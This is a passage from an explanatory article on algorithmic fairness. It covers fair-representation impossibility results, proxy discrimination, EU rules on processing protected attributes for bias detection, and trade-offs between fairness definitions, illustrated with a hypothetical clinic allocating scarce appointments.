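Better data or a better model can't reduce these minimums. If the rule selects 35% of each group, the rejected people with the positive label make up at least 15% of group A, and the selected people without it make up at least 15% of group B. Accepting a gap of δ between the selection rates lowers the bound on the sum of the two error rates to 0.3 − δ.

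The bound applies to the sum of the groups' error rates, so the total number of errors depends on the sizes of the groups. With 900 people in A and 100 in B, selecting half of each group can produce as few as 30 errors, but selecting a fifth of each produces at least 270. An engineer who maximises overall accuracy under parity will therefore tend to put the errors in the smaller group.

An "error" here is any disagreement with the recorded label. Feldman and colleagues note that lower accuracy may be the desired result if a model was accurate because it reproduced past discrimination. If the 30-point gap comes from biased records, some of these errors are corrections. The proof holds whether or not the records are biased, so somebody has to judge whether the labels are sound before deciding whether the lost accuracy matters.

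### New populations and new tasks

Lechner and colleagues call the attempt to build one representation that is fair for every later use "basically a futile effort". They prove one result about changes in the population and another about changes in the task.

A change in the population can break parity for any decision rule that doesn't treat everybody alike. Such a rule must select someone in one group and reject someone in the other, so in a population made up only of people like these two, the selection rates are 100% and 0%. This could happen with rank repair. In the earlier example with two groups of five test-takers, a cutoff of 60 on the repaired scores selected the top three people from each group. Suppose another employer uses the same repaired scores and cutoff, but only the top two members of A and the bottom two of B apply. Both applicants from A pass and both from B fail. This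 employer could restore parity by repeating the repair on its four applicants, but it would then no longer be using a representation that an outside party had built in advance.

Such an extreme population is unlikely, but milder shifts are common. Lechner and colleagues mention two job openings that require similar skills but attract different applicants. Their bank example is less convincing. In it, a representation built on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another is used at a branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. A change in group sizes does not by itself affect parity, because each group's selection rate changes only if different kinds of people within that group apply.

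The result about tasks concerns equalized odds and holds even if the population never changes. For a single task, a representation that contains only the correct label is a trivial solution. People with the same label then look identical, so no rule can treat them differently by group. With a second task, the representation can be misused. If it lets a bank predict perfectly who would repay a loan and a university predict perfectly who would graduate, a malicious bank could lend to the people who would graduate, and a malicious university could admit the people who would repay. To guarantee equalized odds no matter who uses it, the representation must ensure that even these rules satisfy the criterion.

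Sort the members of each group into four types: those who would both repay and graduate, only repay, only graduate, or do neither. Equalized odds for the bank's rule requires the share of future graduates to be the same in both groups among those who would repay, and also among those who would not. The university's rule imposes the same condition with the two labels swapped. Together, these conditions fix the ratios between the four types, so each type must make up the same fraction of both groups. The groups then have equal base rates for repayment and for graduation. If either base rate differs, no representation can allow perfect predictions for both tasks and also guarantee equalized odds. (The argument needs two labels that are neither identical nor exact opposites.)

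This is a strong standard because it requires protection against every possible use. Lechner and colleagues distinguish users who want to discriminate, users who only want accuracy, and users who want to be fair. A user who wants to be fair might still find a fair rule in a representation that other users could use unfairly.

Shen and colleagues, working at the same time, showed what remains possible if the population stays fixed and the guarantee covers only some tasks. They use two numbers. One is α, the total variation distance between the groups' representations. The other is β (not the selection rate of Feldman's test), which is 0 if the representation perfectly separates people with the positive label from those with the negative label and 1 if it doesn't separate them at all. They consider seven measures of disparity, covering demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, and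 prove that for each of them

disparity ≤ C × max(α, β),

where C depends on the measure, the base rates and the sizes of the groups. For measures other than demographic parity, where the limit is simply α, linear programming gives the exact worst case.

The reason this works is clearest when both numbers are zero. The representation z then determines the label, so the people with the positive label are exactly those whose z lies in a certain region. Since z has the same distribution in both groups, it also has the same distribution among each group's positives, and any rule based on z selects positives at the same rate in both groups. The guarantee doesn't cover the misleading digit in the hiring example, because only half of all the applicants with a 1 were qualified, which made the digit useless for predicting who was.

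Both numbers can be zero only if the base rates are equal. Otherwise, the better a representation hides the group, the less it can reveal about the label. Shen and colleagues argue that the tasks without a guarantee matter less, since predictions for them would be inaccurate and institutions would be unlikely to deploy those predictions. They hope institutions will behave this way, but the proof does not show it.

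### When removal improves predictions

Jones and Glocker split the aim of fair representations into two conditions. Removal is *effective* if the representation contains no information about the group but an ordinary model's would have contained some. It is *harmless* if the representation keeps everything in the original data that helps predict the label for the people it is tested on.

Jones and Glocker prove that when the test data have the same distribution as the training data, removal either does nothing or loses useful information. The proof assumes an ideal model trained in the ordinary way, which keeps only the information that helps predict the label in the training data. If this model keeps information about the group, that information is equally useful on the test data, so removing it loses something. If the model keeps no such information, there is nothing to remove. They think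 this explains why several earlier benchmark studies, which used test data of this kind, found that removal didn't consistently improve on ordinary training.

Removal can still improve predictions if the link between group and label is an artefact that will disappear when the model is in use. For example, a hospital might use a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports, and the model might make more mistakes with reports in one language. Jones and Glocker simulated such a bias by marking 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy in the training data. They tested the resulting models against the correct labels for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. Where the images revealed the group only weakly, with an AUC below 0.9, the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant. The model could not distinguish the groups, so the correct labels of one largely offset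 the false labels of the other. Where the images revealed the group more clearly, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy.

They then compared removal with ordinary training under three kinds of bias. Removal improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group and preserved it for the other when the groups were easy to tell apart, but substantially reduced accuracy for both when the groups were hard to tell apart.

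An engineer can't learn from the training data alone which situation they are in, because different causal explanations can fit the same records. If one group has more recorded illness, its members may really be ill more often, or doctors may diagnose them more readily. Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem. Someone who knows how the data arose has to decide which links between group and label are legitimate.

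### Harm within a group

Many methods use the protected attribute during training but not when they make decisions. For example, one can massage or reweigh the records and then train a model without the protected column. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) argues that such methods have to work through proxies, and that this can harm the people they are supposed to help.

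Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates. The men had about 11 years of work experience on average and the women about 5. Past hiring decisions depended only on experience, so the employer had hired men far more often. The data also included hair length, which had not affected hiring but was greater on average among women. The researchers trained a model that did not use a candidate's sex, with a constraint that nearly equalised the hiring rates of men and women. The model met the constraint by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and it accepted several men whose experience would not have been enough without their long hair.

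Employers are unlikely to deliberately give a hiring model data on hair length, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test with data on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme at a large American university. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates. To imitate past discrimination, they relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features, such as country and research interests, predicted sex only weakly (AUC 0.59). When they applied the constraint, 43 applicants in the test data went from admission to rejection. Five of these were women, each with a profile more typical of the male applicants.

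Group-specific thresholds avoid this problem. An employer narrowing a gap in selection rates loses the least accuracy by accepting the most promising rejected members of one group and rejecting the least promising accepted members of the other. This keeps the order of candidates within each group. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for the same pair of selection rates, a method that doesn't use each candidate's group can never be more accurate than the best pair of thresholds.

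They also compared the two approaches on five public datasets. The table gives the selection rate of the protected group as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% is parity. They set the thresholds to match the constrained model's accuracy.

| Prediction (protected attribute) | Unconstrained model | Constrained model, attribute used only in training | Group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
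| High income (sex) | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to bank marketing (marital status) | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default (sex) | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee departure (marital status) | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer departure (marital status) | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The constraint barely helped with employee departures and made the disparity slightly worse for income and credit. The method's use of an approximation may partly explain these results, but the theorem applies to any method that withholds the attribute from the decision. The theorem assumes accurate estimates of each person's chance of having the positive label, and it concerns demographic parity, not equal opportunity.

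If the other features reveal the attribute completely, a powerful enough model can reconstruct it and apply a separate threshold to each group. The employer then complies only formally with a ban on considering sex. Lipton and colleagues add that these methods give employers an incentive to collect features that predict sex but are irrelevant to the job, because better proxies make parity easier to achieve.

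### The need to hold the attribute

To remove an attribute, an organisation must first know that attribute for at least the people in its training data. An auditor also needs to know it to run Feldman's test.

In the European Union this conflicts with data protection law. With narrow exceptions, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The AI Act of 2024 added an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

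The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the exception in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the new Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Organisations can use the exception only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would be inadequate. They must limit re-use of the data they process, keep them secure and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The European Commission had proposed to require only that the processing be "necessary", but the Parliament and the member states insisted on "strictly necessary".

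Article 4a permits this work but does not require it. It seems to suit some methods better than others. A company can train an encoder and then delete the ethnicity column, but rank repair and group-specific thresholds need the ethnicity of every new applicant, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete that data. Deletion also makes it harder to repeat the attribute removal when the population changes.

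The law may change again under a separate proposal, the data omnibus, which would amend the data protection rules themselves. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states agreed on 21 October on a negotiating position, not yet law, that would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

Data can also lack other facts that a fair decision needs. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a lender that wants to predict defaults. The lender considers wealth a legitimate factor but is unsure about postcodes, which are correlated with race. A postcode can also carry legitimate information, such as the fact that a town's only large factory is about to close. If the lender blocks the influence of postcodes to be safe, it loses this information too.

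The LatentPre method adds a hidden attribute to a causal model of the data to represent the missing factor, here the local economy. The method lets this attribute affect both the suspect features and the label, but assumes that it is independent of race. An algorithm alternates between estimating the hidden attribute from the other data and re-estimating the model's probabilities. It then draws new records from the model, in which neither race nor postcode directly affects the label, and drops the hidden attribute. The hidden attribute's effects would be ambiguous if the data contained only one sign of it, so LatentPre splits the suspect features into two sets that are as nearly independent of each other as possible, given the other attributes. These two sets and the label provide three separate signs of the hidden factor.

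Zheng and colleagues report consistently good combinations of fairness and accuracy, but the assumption of independence is questionable. If factories close more often in towns where one ethnic group lives, the local economy is not independent of race, and LatentPre can keep only the part of the economic signal that is independent. LatentPre also takes the protected attribute as an input, so an organisation that has no record of it can't use the method.

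## The two definitions applied to the same scarce resource

The hypothetical clinic knows which group each patient belongs to, so it can follow any of the rules described so far when it fills its 20 appointments. Its test flags 20 people in group A, 80% of whom are ill, and 40 in group B, 40% of whom are ill.

| Rule | Appointments, A | Appointments, B | Ill patients seen, A | Ill patients seen, B | Total |
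|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most ill patients seen | 20 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Demographic parity | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Equal opportunity | 6.67 | 13.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 10.67 |
| Max-min fairness between groups | 6.67 | 13.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 10.67 |
| Proportional fairness between groups | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Equal lottery among all 200 people | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The fractions are averages. To give A 6.67 appointments, the clinic can give six to A and 13 to B, then draw lots for the last one so that A wins it two times in three.

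Let a and b be the numbers of appointments the clinic gives to flagged people in A and B. The clinic then sees 0.8a + 0.4b ill patients, which is highest when A gets all 20 appointments. Demographic parity requires a = b, because the groups are the same size. Equal opportunity requires the clinic to see the same share of each group's ill members. Each group has 20 ill members, so 0.8a must equal 0.4b, and B needs twice as many appointments as A. A lottery among all 60 flagged people that ignored their group would produce the same split on average. Max-min fairness makes the smaller of 0.8a and 0.4b as large as possible, which also happens when the two are equal. Proportional fairness maximises their product, 0.32ab, which with 20 appointments is largest at 10 each.

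Proportional fairness matches demographic parity here only because all the flagged people within a group are equally likely to be ill. Suppose a second test showed that four of the 20 flagged people in A were certainly ill, leaving 12 ill among the other 16. The clinic would see those four first, and each later appointment in A would have a 75% chance of reaching an ill person. Proportional fairness would then give A 9.33 appointments and B 10.67, while demographic parity would still require 10 each.

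### When equal opportunity and max-min fairness separate

Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that max-min fairness between groups and equal opportunity select the same allocation under the following conditions. The allocator uses its whole capacity, which covers less than half the population, and reaches as many people with the positive label as equal opportunity permits. It can apply a different rule to each group. Extra places always help a group, because it always has more members with the positive label to reach. The groups have equal base rates. The clinic meets all these conditions.

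Now suppose that the base rates differ because B has 30 ill members instead of 20, and that the test flags none of the extra ten. Equal opportunity then gives A five appointments and B 15, so the clinic sees 20% of the ill people in each group (four of 20 in A and six of 30 in B). Max-min fairness still gives A 6.67 appointments and B 13.33, because each appointment reaches as many ill people as before.

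The ten extra patients gain nothing from equal opportunity, since the clinic still gives all its appointments to flagged people. The only effect of their illness is that 1.67 appointments move from flagged people in A to flagged people in B. Under max-min fairness, however, an ill person in B now has an 18% chance of an appointment, compared with 27% in A.

This disagreement arises because Bachmat and Livni Navon measure a group's utility as the number of its ill members who get an appointment, divided by the group's total membership. If they divided by the number of ill members instead, max-min fairness would give 5 and 15 as well. Proportional fairness gives 10 each under both measures, because switching between them only divides each group's utility by a constant, which doesn't affect the result of Nash's rule.

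### Who counts as a user

The allocation definitions don't use a protected attribute unless somebody treats the groups as the users. Max-min fairness is then still symmetric, so if A and B swapped test results, they would also swap appointments. But it protects only the groups that are treated as users. Suppose each group is half men and half women, and the men and women in it have identical test results. A clinic that applied max-min fairness between men and women could give ten appointments to men in group A, ten to women in group A, and none to group B. It would see eight ill men and eight ill women, which is the best possible result for both sexes.

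A clinic could also treat each person as a user and maximise the smallest chance that any ill person has of an appointment. Both groups have ill people among the flagged and the unflagged, and the clinic cannot tell who they are, so it would have to give everyone the same 10% chance. This is the equal lottery in the table. The eight ill people whom the test missed would then have a chance of an appointment, but the clinic would see only four ill patients on average.

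The result is even odder if the clinic equalises each person's expected benefit, meaning their chance of an appointment multiplied by their probability of being ill. The clinic must then give people a better chance of an appointment the less likely they are to be ill. About 19 of the 20 appointments would go to unflagged people, and the clinic would see an average of 1.5 ill patients.

Applying max-min fairness to groups avoids this waste but can fail to help the people who are worst off. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, describe a group with a high average that contains the worst-off individuals in the population. A rule that helps the group with the lowest average does not help these individuals. Hertweck et al. would instead use the average utility of the worst-off 5% of individuals, which depends less on a single outlier than the usual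 minimum does. At the clinic, the ill people whom the test misses make up 4% of each group, and every rule in the table except the lottery gives them no chance.

Groups also differ in size, which matters for proportional fairness. Suppose the clinic divides B at random into two groups of 50, B1 and B2, in its records. Maximising the plain sum of the logarithms would give each of the three groups 6.67 appointments, so B's total would rise from 10 to 13.33 only because B was recorded as two groups. The same weakness let the owner of the long flow gain by splitting it. Bachmat and Livni Navon therefore multiply each group's logarithm by its share of the population. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, A gets 10 appointments again, and B1 and B2 get five each.

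### An objective or an equality

Hertweck and colleagues distinguish definitions that set a condition from those that set something to optimise. An auditor can check a condition such as equal opportunity from the results alone. To check max-min fairness, the auditor must also know which other allocations the clinic could have made, since 5.33 ill patients from each group is max-min fair only if no other allocation gets both groups above 5.33.

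Conditions are easier to audit, but bad allocations can satisfy them. The equal lottery satisfies every group criterion in the clinic's earlier table. In each group, it selects 10% of the people, including 10% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, and 20% of those selected are ill. But it selects four ill patients on average, a quarter as many as the clinic could see. A clinic that sees nobody also satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity. Max-min fairness rules out seeing nobody, because any appointment that could help the worst-off group must go to that group. Alpha-fairness also rules it out, because its objective always rises when a group gains.

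Making an advantaged group worse off without helping anyone else is called *levelling down*. Engineers usually do it unintentionally, when they look for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality and that model happens to level down. Suppose the clinic's test flagged 48 people in B instead of 40, still with 16 ill. The clinic would then see, on average, two healthy people in B for every ill one, and each healthy person seen counts as a mistake. In A, it would see one healthy person for every four ill ones. Equal opportunity requires the clinic to see the same number of ill patients from each group, so the net loss of accuracy in B would outweigh the net gain in A. The most accurate rule that satisfied equal opportunity would be to see nobody.

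The clinic can avoid this by filling every appointment. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that when a fixed number of places must all be used, minimising any standard measure of error is the same as maximising the number of positives found.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a less extreme version. A hypothetical model for predicting lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Engineers can reclassify borderline Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. When this becomes too inaccurate, they can close the rest of the gap by reclassifying borderline white patients as low risk, which causes more cancers to be missed without finding any others. Even so, this is often the most accurate way to reach parity, because changing borderline predictions reduces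 accuracy only slightly in either group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular toolkit, with three different fairness constraints. Each time, the rate rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the other. Reports on such methods normally give only the gap between groups, which would be the same if everyone had become worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite Zietlow and colleagues' work on computer vision, where most methods reduced the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

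Equalising error rates between groups can never give the worst-off group a lower error rate than max-min fairness does. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) considers the model that makes the largest group error as small as possible. Suppose this model's errors are 10% for one group and 20% for the other. No available model has a largest error below 20%, so one that equalises the errors must have an error of at least 20% for both groups, which makes the first group worse off and the second no better off. The paper mentions models that predict which children are at risk of abuse at home. Most of the families involved are disadvantaged, so raising one group's error rate would mostly harm disadvantaged families rather than rich ones.

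With more than two groups, plain max-min fairness can still leave groups above the minimum worse off than they need to be. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) therefore chooses, among the models with the smallest possible worst group error, one with the smallest second-worst error, and so on. This resembles the filling procedure for network flows, which keeps raising the other rates after a bottleneck has fixed the lowest ones.

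Error rates differ from appointments because a correct diagnosis for a patient in A doesn't use up one for a patient in B, while an appointment for A is one that B can't have. Goethals and colleagues prove that this competition for appointments removes the conflict between equality and helping the worst-off group. They assume a fixed capacity and a harm, such as the share of ill people who go unseen, that always falls in a group when the allocator selects more of its members. If one group suffers less harm than the worst-off group, the allocator can reduce the largest harm by moving a little capacity to the worst-off group, and it can keep doing this until the harms are equal.

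Moving 13.33 appointments from A to B is therefore redistribution, even though the clinic sees fewer ill patients in total. Leaving appointments empty would be levelling down.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum that every group must reach, such as a minimum selection rate. On census data about income, they raised women's rate of positive predictions to the men's rate without lowering the men's. This reduced accuracy more than the usual way of reaching parity does. It also increased the total number of positive decisions, which is possible for a lender with spare funds but not for a clinic with only 20 appointments.

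### Defences of strict equality

Some philosophers hold that equality is good in itself. On this view, abolishing public housing would be an improvement in one respect, because nobody would have better access to it than anyone else. Somebody who values only equality can also accept the empty clinic. But most egalitarians care about welfare too, so they can prefer an allocation in which the clinic sees 5.33 ill patients from each group to one in which it sees none, even though both are equal.

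A more practical defence is that some advantages cannot be extended to everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of American colleges that spend far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's. The colleges could not afford this for every team, so equality requires cutting the men's budgets. This is a good reason to take from the advantaged group, but it depends on money being scarce. The same reasoning would justify moving appointments from A to B, but not missing cancers in white patients when doing so finds no additional cancers in Black patients.

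Levelling down can also put pressure on those in charge. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. Similarly, a developer could withhold a good model from everyone until it worked for every group, to give the company a commercial reason to fix it. A constraint inside a training algorithm creates no such pressure if nobody knows about the loss or has to respond to it.

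Policies with opposite purposes can produce the same equal result. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. The Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). Black and white residents had equal access because nobody could use the pools, and the city had made clear that it preferred this to letting them swim together. An auditor who saw only the access rates for Jackson and Benton County could not tell the two policies apart.

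Hertweck and colleagues offer a better defence by giving equality a more limited role. They start from an ideal for individuals, such as giving the worst-off person as much as possible, and, since real decisions always fall short of it, ask whether the shortfalls systematically disadvantage one group. Consider six workers who earn €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60 an hour. The lowest wage is €10 however the workers are grouped. But if one group has the three lowest wages, the group averages are €20 and €50. If the wages alternate between the groups, the averages are €30 and €40. Comparing the groups can thus reveal an injustice that the lowest wage does not.

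Mittelstadt and colleagues agree that parity measures are useful for diagnosis. But a test that uncovers a problem is not necessarily a good target to optimise. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing their own comparisons could still level down.

### Information gaps

Equal opportunity gave B two thirds of the clinic's appointments, although the groups are the same size and equally ill. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that this is a general result of information gaps. They say that one group has *tail dominance* over another if, at every risk level above some point, a larger share of the first group has a predicted risk above that level. At the clinic, the test puts 20% of A but nobody in B above a risk of 40%.

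If the clinic gives its appointments to the people with the highest predicted risk, A gets them all. Under max-min fairness, B's selection rate must be at least as high as A's, because appointments in B reach fewer ill people and B needs more of them to do as well as A. Equal opportunity requires the same when base rates are equal. Both definitions are then stricter than demographic parity, in that they go beyond equal selection rates and favour the group the clinic knows less about.

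Bachmat and Livni Navon also prove a minimum for the difference in selection rates. Suppose that, over a range of risk levels, A's share above each level exceeds B's by at least η, and that less than a share η of either group falls within any interval of width β. Under some further conditions, B's selection rate is higher than A's by at least

ηβ / t,

where t is the cutoff for B. The guaranteed difference can be small: with η at 1%, β at 2% and t at 5%, it is 0.4 percentage points. It grows as t falls, which happens when the allocator can't find anyone in B with a high predicted risk.

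Decision makers often know more about one group than another. Scouts know more about the potential of older children than of younger ones, and grant committees know more about established researchers than about new faculty. Bachmat and Livni Navon simulated two equal-sized groups with the same average risk, in which the predictions for one group were much more spread out. This simulation had 100 places and about 23 positives per 10,000 people. They also ran one with 1,500 places, about 36 positives per 10,000 people, and a different kind of tail dominance.

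| Places | Rule | Share of places for the better-known group | Positives found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Most positives found | 100% | 1.6 |
| 100 | Max-min fairness | just over 25% | 1.1 |
| 100 | Proportional fairness | about 50% | 1.3 |
| 1,500 | Most positives found | over 80% | 11.7 |
| 1,500 | Max-min fairness | 43% | 10.8 |
| 1,500 | Proportional fairness | about 52% | 11.2 |

Max-min fairness lost about 31% of the positives with 100 places but only 8% with 1,500. The simulations also differ in other ways, but capacity has the same effect in the clinic. With up to 20 appointments, equal opportunity always reduces the number of ill patients the clinic can see by a third. With 60 appointments, the clinic can see everyone whom the test flags, which satisfies equal opportunity without reducing the number of ill patients seen.

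The loss rises from zero to 5.33 patients at 20 appointments, then falls back to zero at 60. Goethals and colleagues found a similar bell shape in experiments on several measures of performance. They conclude that fairness causes little loss when capacity is very small, whereas Bachmat and Livni Navon warn of large losses in that situation. Both are right because they measure the loss differently. Goethals and colleagues measure it in percentage points, and a tiny capacity can change accuracy or the true positive rate only slightly. Bachmat and Livni Navon mainly compare the loss with what the same capacity could have achieved.

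Goethals and colleagues also bound the loss. The true positive rate can fall by at most the share of the population whose places the allocator reassigns, divided by the base rate. The clinic reassigns 13.33 appointments among 200 people with a base rate of 20%, so its true positive rate can fall by at most 33 percentage points. It falls less than that, from 40% to 27%, because many of the reassigned appointments still go to ill people.

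### Proportional fairness as a compromise

Proportional fairness lies between max-min fairness and maximising the total. Bachmat and Livni Navon make this exact by splitting its objective in two. Let wᵢ be group i's share of the population, uᵢ its utility, and sᵢ its share of the ill patients whom the clinic sees. If T is the share of the whole population who are ill and get an appointment, then

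sum of wᵢ log uᵢ = log T − sum of wᵢ log(wᵢ / sᵢ).

The last sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. It is zero when each group's share of the ill patients seen equals its share of the population, as under max-min fairness at the clinic. It is infinite if a group gets nothing.

Without the logarithms, the formula says that proportional fairness takes the total benefit and multiplies it by a penalty factor between 0 and 1:

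| Appointments, A and B | Ill patients seen | Penalty factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 and 5 | 14 | 0.70 | 9.8 |
| 10 and 10 | 12 | 0.94 | 11.3 |
| 6.67 and 13.33 | 10.67 | 1 | 10.67 |

Engineers who trade fairness against accuracy usually subtract a penalty instead and must choose its weight, whereas here the definition fixes it. Bachmat and Livni Navon leave open how the two approaches compare in practice.

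Proportional fairness, the compromise, limits the price of fairness when the information gap is very wide. Let q be the probability that an appointment in B reaches an ill person, and keep A's at 80%. Out of a possible 16 ill patients, the clinic sees 32q / (0.8 + q) under max-min fairness and 8 + 10q under proportional fairness. As q approaches 0, the first number falls to 0 and the second to 8.

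| q | Max-min fairness or equal opportunity | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10.67 | 12 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 10 |
| 2% | 0.78 | 8.2 |
| 0.2% | 0.08 | 8.02 |

At 20%, the test provides no information about B, because 20% is the base rate. The last two rows describe a rarer illness, with 20 ill people in groups of 1,000 and 10,000. In the last row, max-min fairness and equal opportunity send nearly every appointment to B, where almost all go to healthy people. The clinic could have seen 200 times as many ill patients as it does, and this ratio has no upper limit as q approaches zero. Proportional fairness still gives A half the appointments, so the clinic always sees at least eight ill patients.

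Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that this holds generally for two groups of equal size. Proportional fairness achieves at least half of the greatest possible benefit, even if appointments become less valuable as the clinic moves down each group's list. For two users, Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 8.6% under proportional fairness and 11% under max-min fairness. The clinic's losses of 25% and 33% can exceed these bounds because the bounds assume that both users would gain equally if they had the whole resource to themselves. With all 20 appointments, A would have 16 ill patients seen and B only eight.

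The guaranteed fraction is one half only when the groups are equal in size. Otherwise, it is the population share of the group that would benefit most without a fairness rule. If A made up a tenth of the population, it would get two of the 20 appointments, and the clinic might see as few as 1.6 ill patients instead of 16. The guarantee also assumes that the predicted risks are calibrated within each group, and any calibration error is subtracted from the guaranteed benefit. This can matter a lot when positives are rare. In the simulation with 100 places, the greatest possible benefit was 0.016% of the population, so an error of 0.01% would exceed the guaranteed half.

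### Achievable equal opportunity

The large loss in utility under equal opportunity comes from patients whom the clinic could not find anyway. Bachmat and Livni Navon propose leaving these patients out of the comparison. For each group, they calculate how many people with the positive label the allocator could reach if that group received the whole capacity. *Achievable equal opportunity* requires the allocator to reach the same fraction of that number in every group.

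Since the clinic could reach 16 ill people in A or eight in B, it gives each group ten appointments and sees eight ill people in A and four in B. The total is 12, the same as under proportional fairness. Adding ten unflagged ill people to B would change nothing, because the clinic still could not reach them. If there were enough appointments for everyone, the clinic could reach all the ill people, and the definition would become ordinary equal opportunity.

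With m groups, this rule achieves at least 1/m of the greatest possible benefit if the allocator can choose a separate rule for each group. The clinic's 12 patients exceed its guaranteed minimum of eight, but the bound is tight. If there are ten equal-sized groups, and places in one of them are 100 times as likely to reach a positive as places in the others, achievable equal opportunity gives every group the same number of places. This produces 10.9% of the greatest possible benefit, barely above the guaranteed 10%.

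This definition's weakness is that it treats the information gap as fixed. If the clinic's records for B worsened until only 20% of flagged people there were ill, B would still get ten appointments, but they would reach two ill people instead of four. Group A would lose nothing. Under ordinary equal opportunity, B's allocation would rise to 16 appointments and the total number of ill patients seen would fall from 10.67 to 6.4, so the clinic would have a strong reason to improve the records. Hardt and colleagues valued equal opportunity for this kind of incentive. With a test as good for B as for A, the clinic could give each group ten appointments and see 16 ill patients, as many as without a fairness rule.

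## Removing the attribute when places are limited

The clinic could choose between those rules only because it knew each patient's group. If it deletes the group column, it cannot distinguish between the 60 people its test flags. Of these, 32 are ill, so a model trained on the remaining data estimates a 53% chance of illness for each. That is too low for flagged people in group A, 80% of whom are ill, and too high for those in group B, 40% of whom are ill.

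The clinic then has to draw lots among the 60, and on average A gets 6.67 of the 20 appointments and B gets 13.33. Equal opportunity and max-min fairness require the same split, but the draw matches it only because the test happens to catch 16 ill people in each group. If the test still flagged 40 people in B but only eight of them were ill, the draw would give appointments to an average of 5.33 ill people in A and 2.67 in B. Deleting the column does not achieve demographic parity either, because the selection rates are 6.7% for A and 13.3% for B.

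Rank repair gives the two groups equal shares of the appointments on average. Each flagged person gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. People are then ranked within their group, with ties broken by lot. The top 20 in each group have a score of 1 and keep it. The next 20 are unflagged in A but flagged in B, so they get the midpoint, 0.5. The remaining 60 in each group get 0. The clinic draws its 20 patients from the 40 people with a repaired score of 1, so each group gets ten appointments on average.

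| Appointments | Method | To A | To B | Ill patients seen, A | Ill patients seen, B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Column deleted | 6.67 | 13.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 10.67 |
| 20 | Rank repair | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 60 | Column deleted | 20 | 40 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 60 | Rank repair | 30 | 30 | 16.5 | 12 | 28.5 |

With 20 appointments, rank repair moves some from B to A, where they are more likely to go to someone who is ill. With 60, the clinic could see everyone the test flags. Rank repair instead gives ten appointments to unflagged people in A, who each have a 5% chance of being ill, and turns away ten flagged people in B.

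Neither method measures whether anyone's share is large enough. If the clinic had only two appointments, rank repair would give one to each group, and parity would still hold. Parity would also hold if the clinic gave its 20 appointments to the people with the lowest repaired scores, although the clinic would then see only about 1.2 ill patients. That allocation would violate max-min fairness because both groups could do better, but the clinic would need the attribute column it had deleted to apply that criterion.

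### One cutoff for everyone

Most allocators have a finer score than the clinic's yes-or-no test. They rank people and serve those with the highest scores until the places run out. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, studied how fair this can be when everyone faces the same cutoff. They ruled out group-specific cutoffs on legal grounds. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, for example, forbids employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex.

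Their method looks for the cutoff that minimises

α × (share of positives missed) + β × (false positive rate) + γ × (gap in true positive rates between groups),

where the weights express the allocator's priorities. It then finds the cutoff that would exactly fill the available places, and uses whichever of the two cutoffs is higher.

Singh and colleagues tested this on income, reoffending and diabetes data, with places for 25% of the people. Capacity determined the cutoff in 80.8% of 9,000 runs. In those runs the fairness weight γ had no effect, because the allocator served people from the top until the places ran out. The percentage depends on the weights they tried. Capacity determined the cutoff in 32% of runs with α at 0.5, and in all runs with α at 3 or more.

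In the other runs, the chosen cutoff was too high to fill all the places. On the COMPAS data, raising γ from 0.5 to 3 reduced the average gap between racial groups from 19.5 to 16.4 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of positives found from 32.5% to 26.2%. With a fixed score and a single cutoff, the allocator can narrow the gap only by levelling down.

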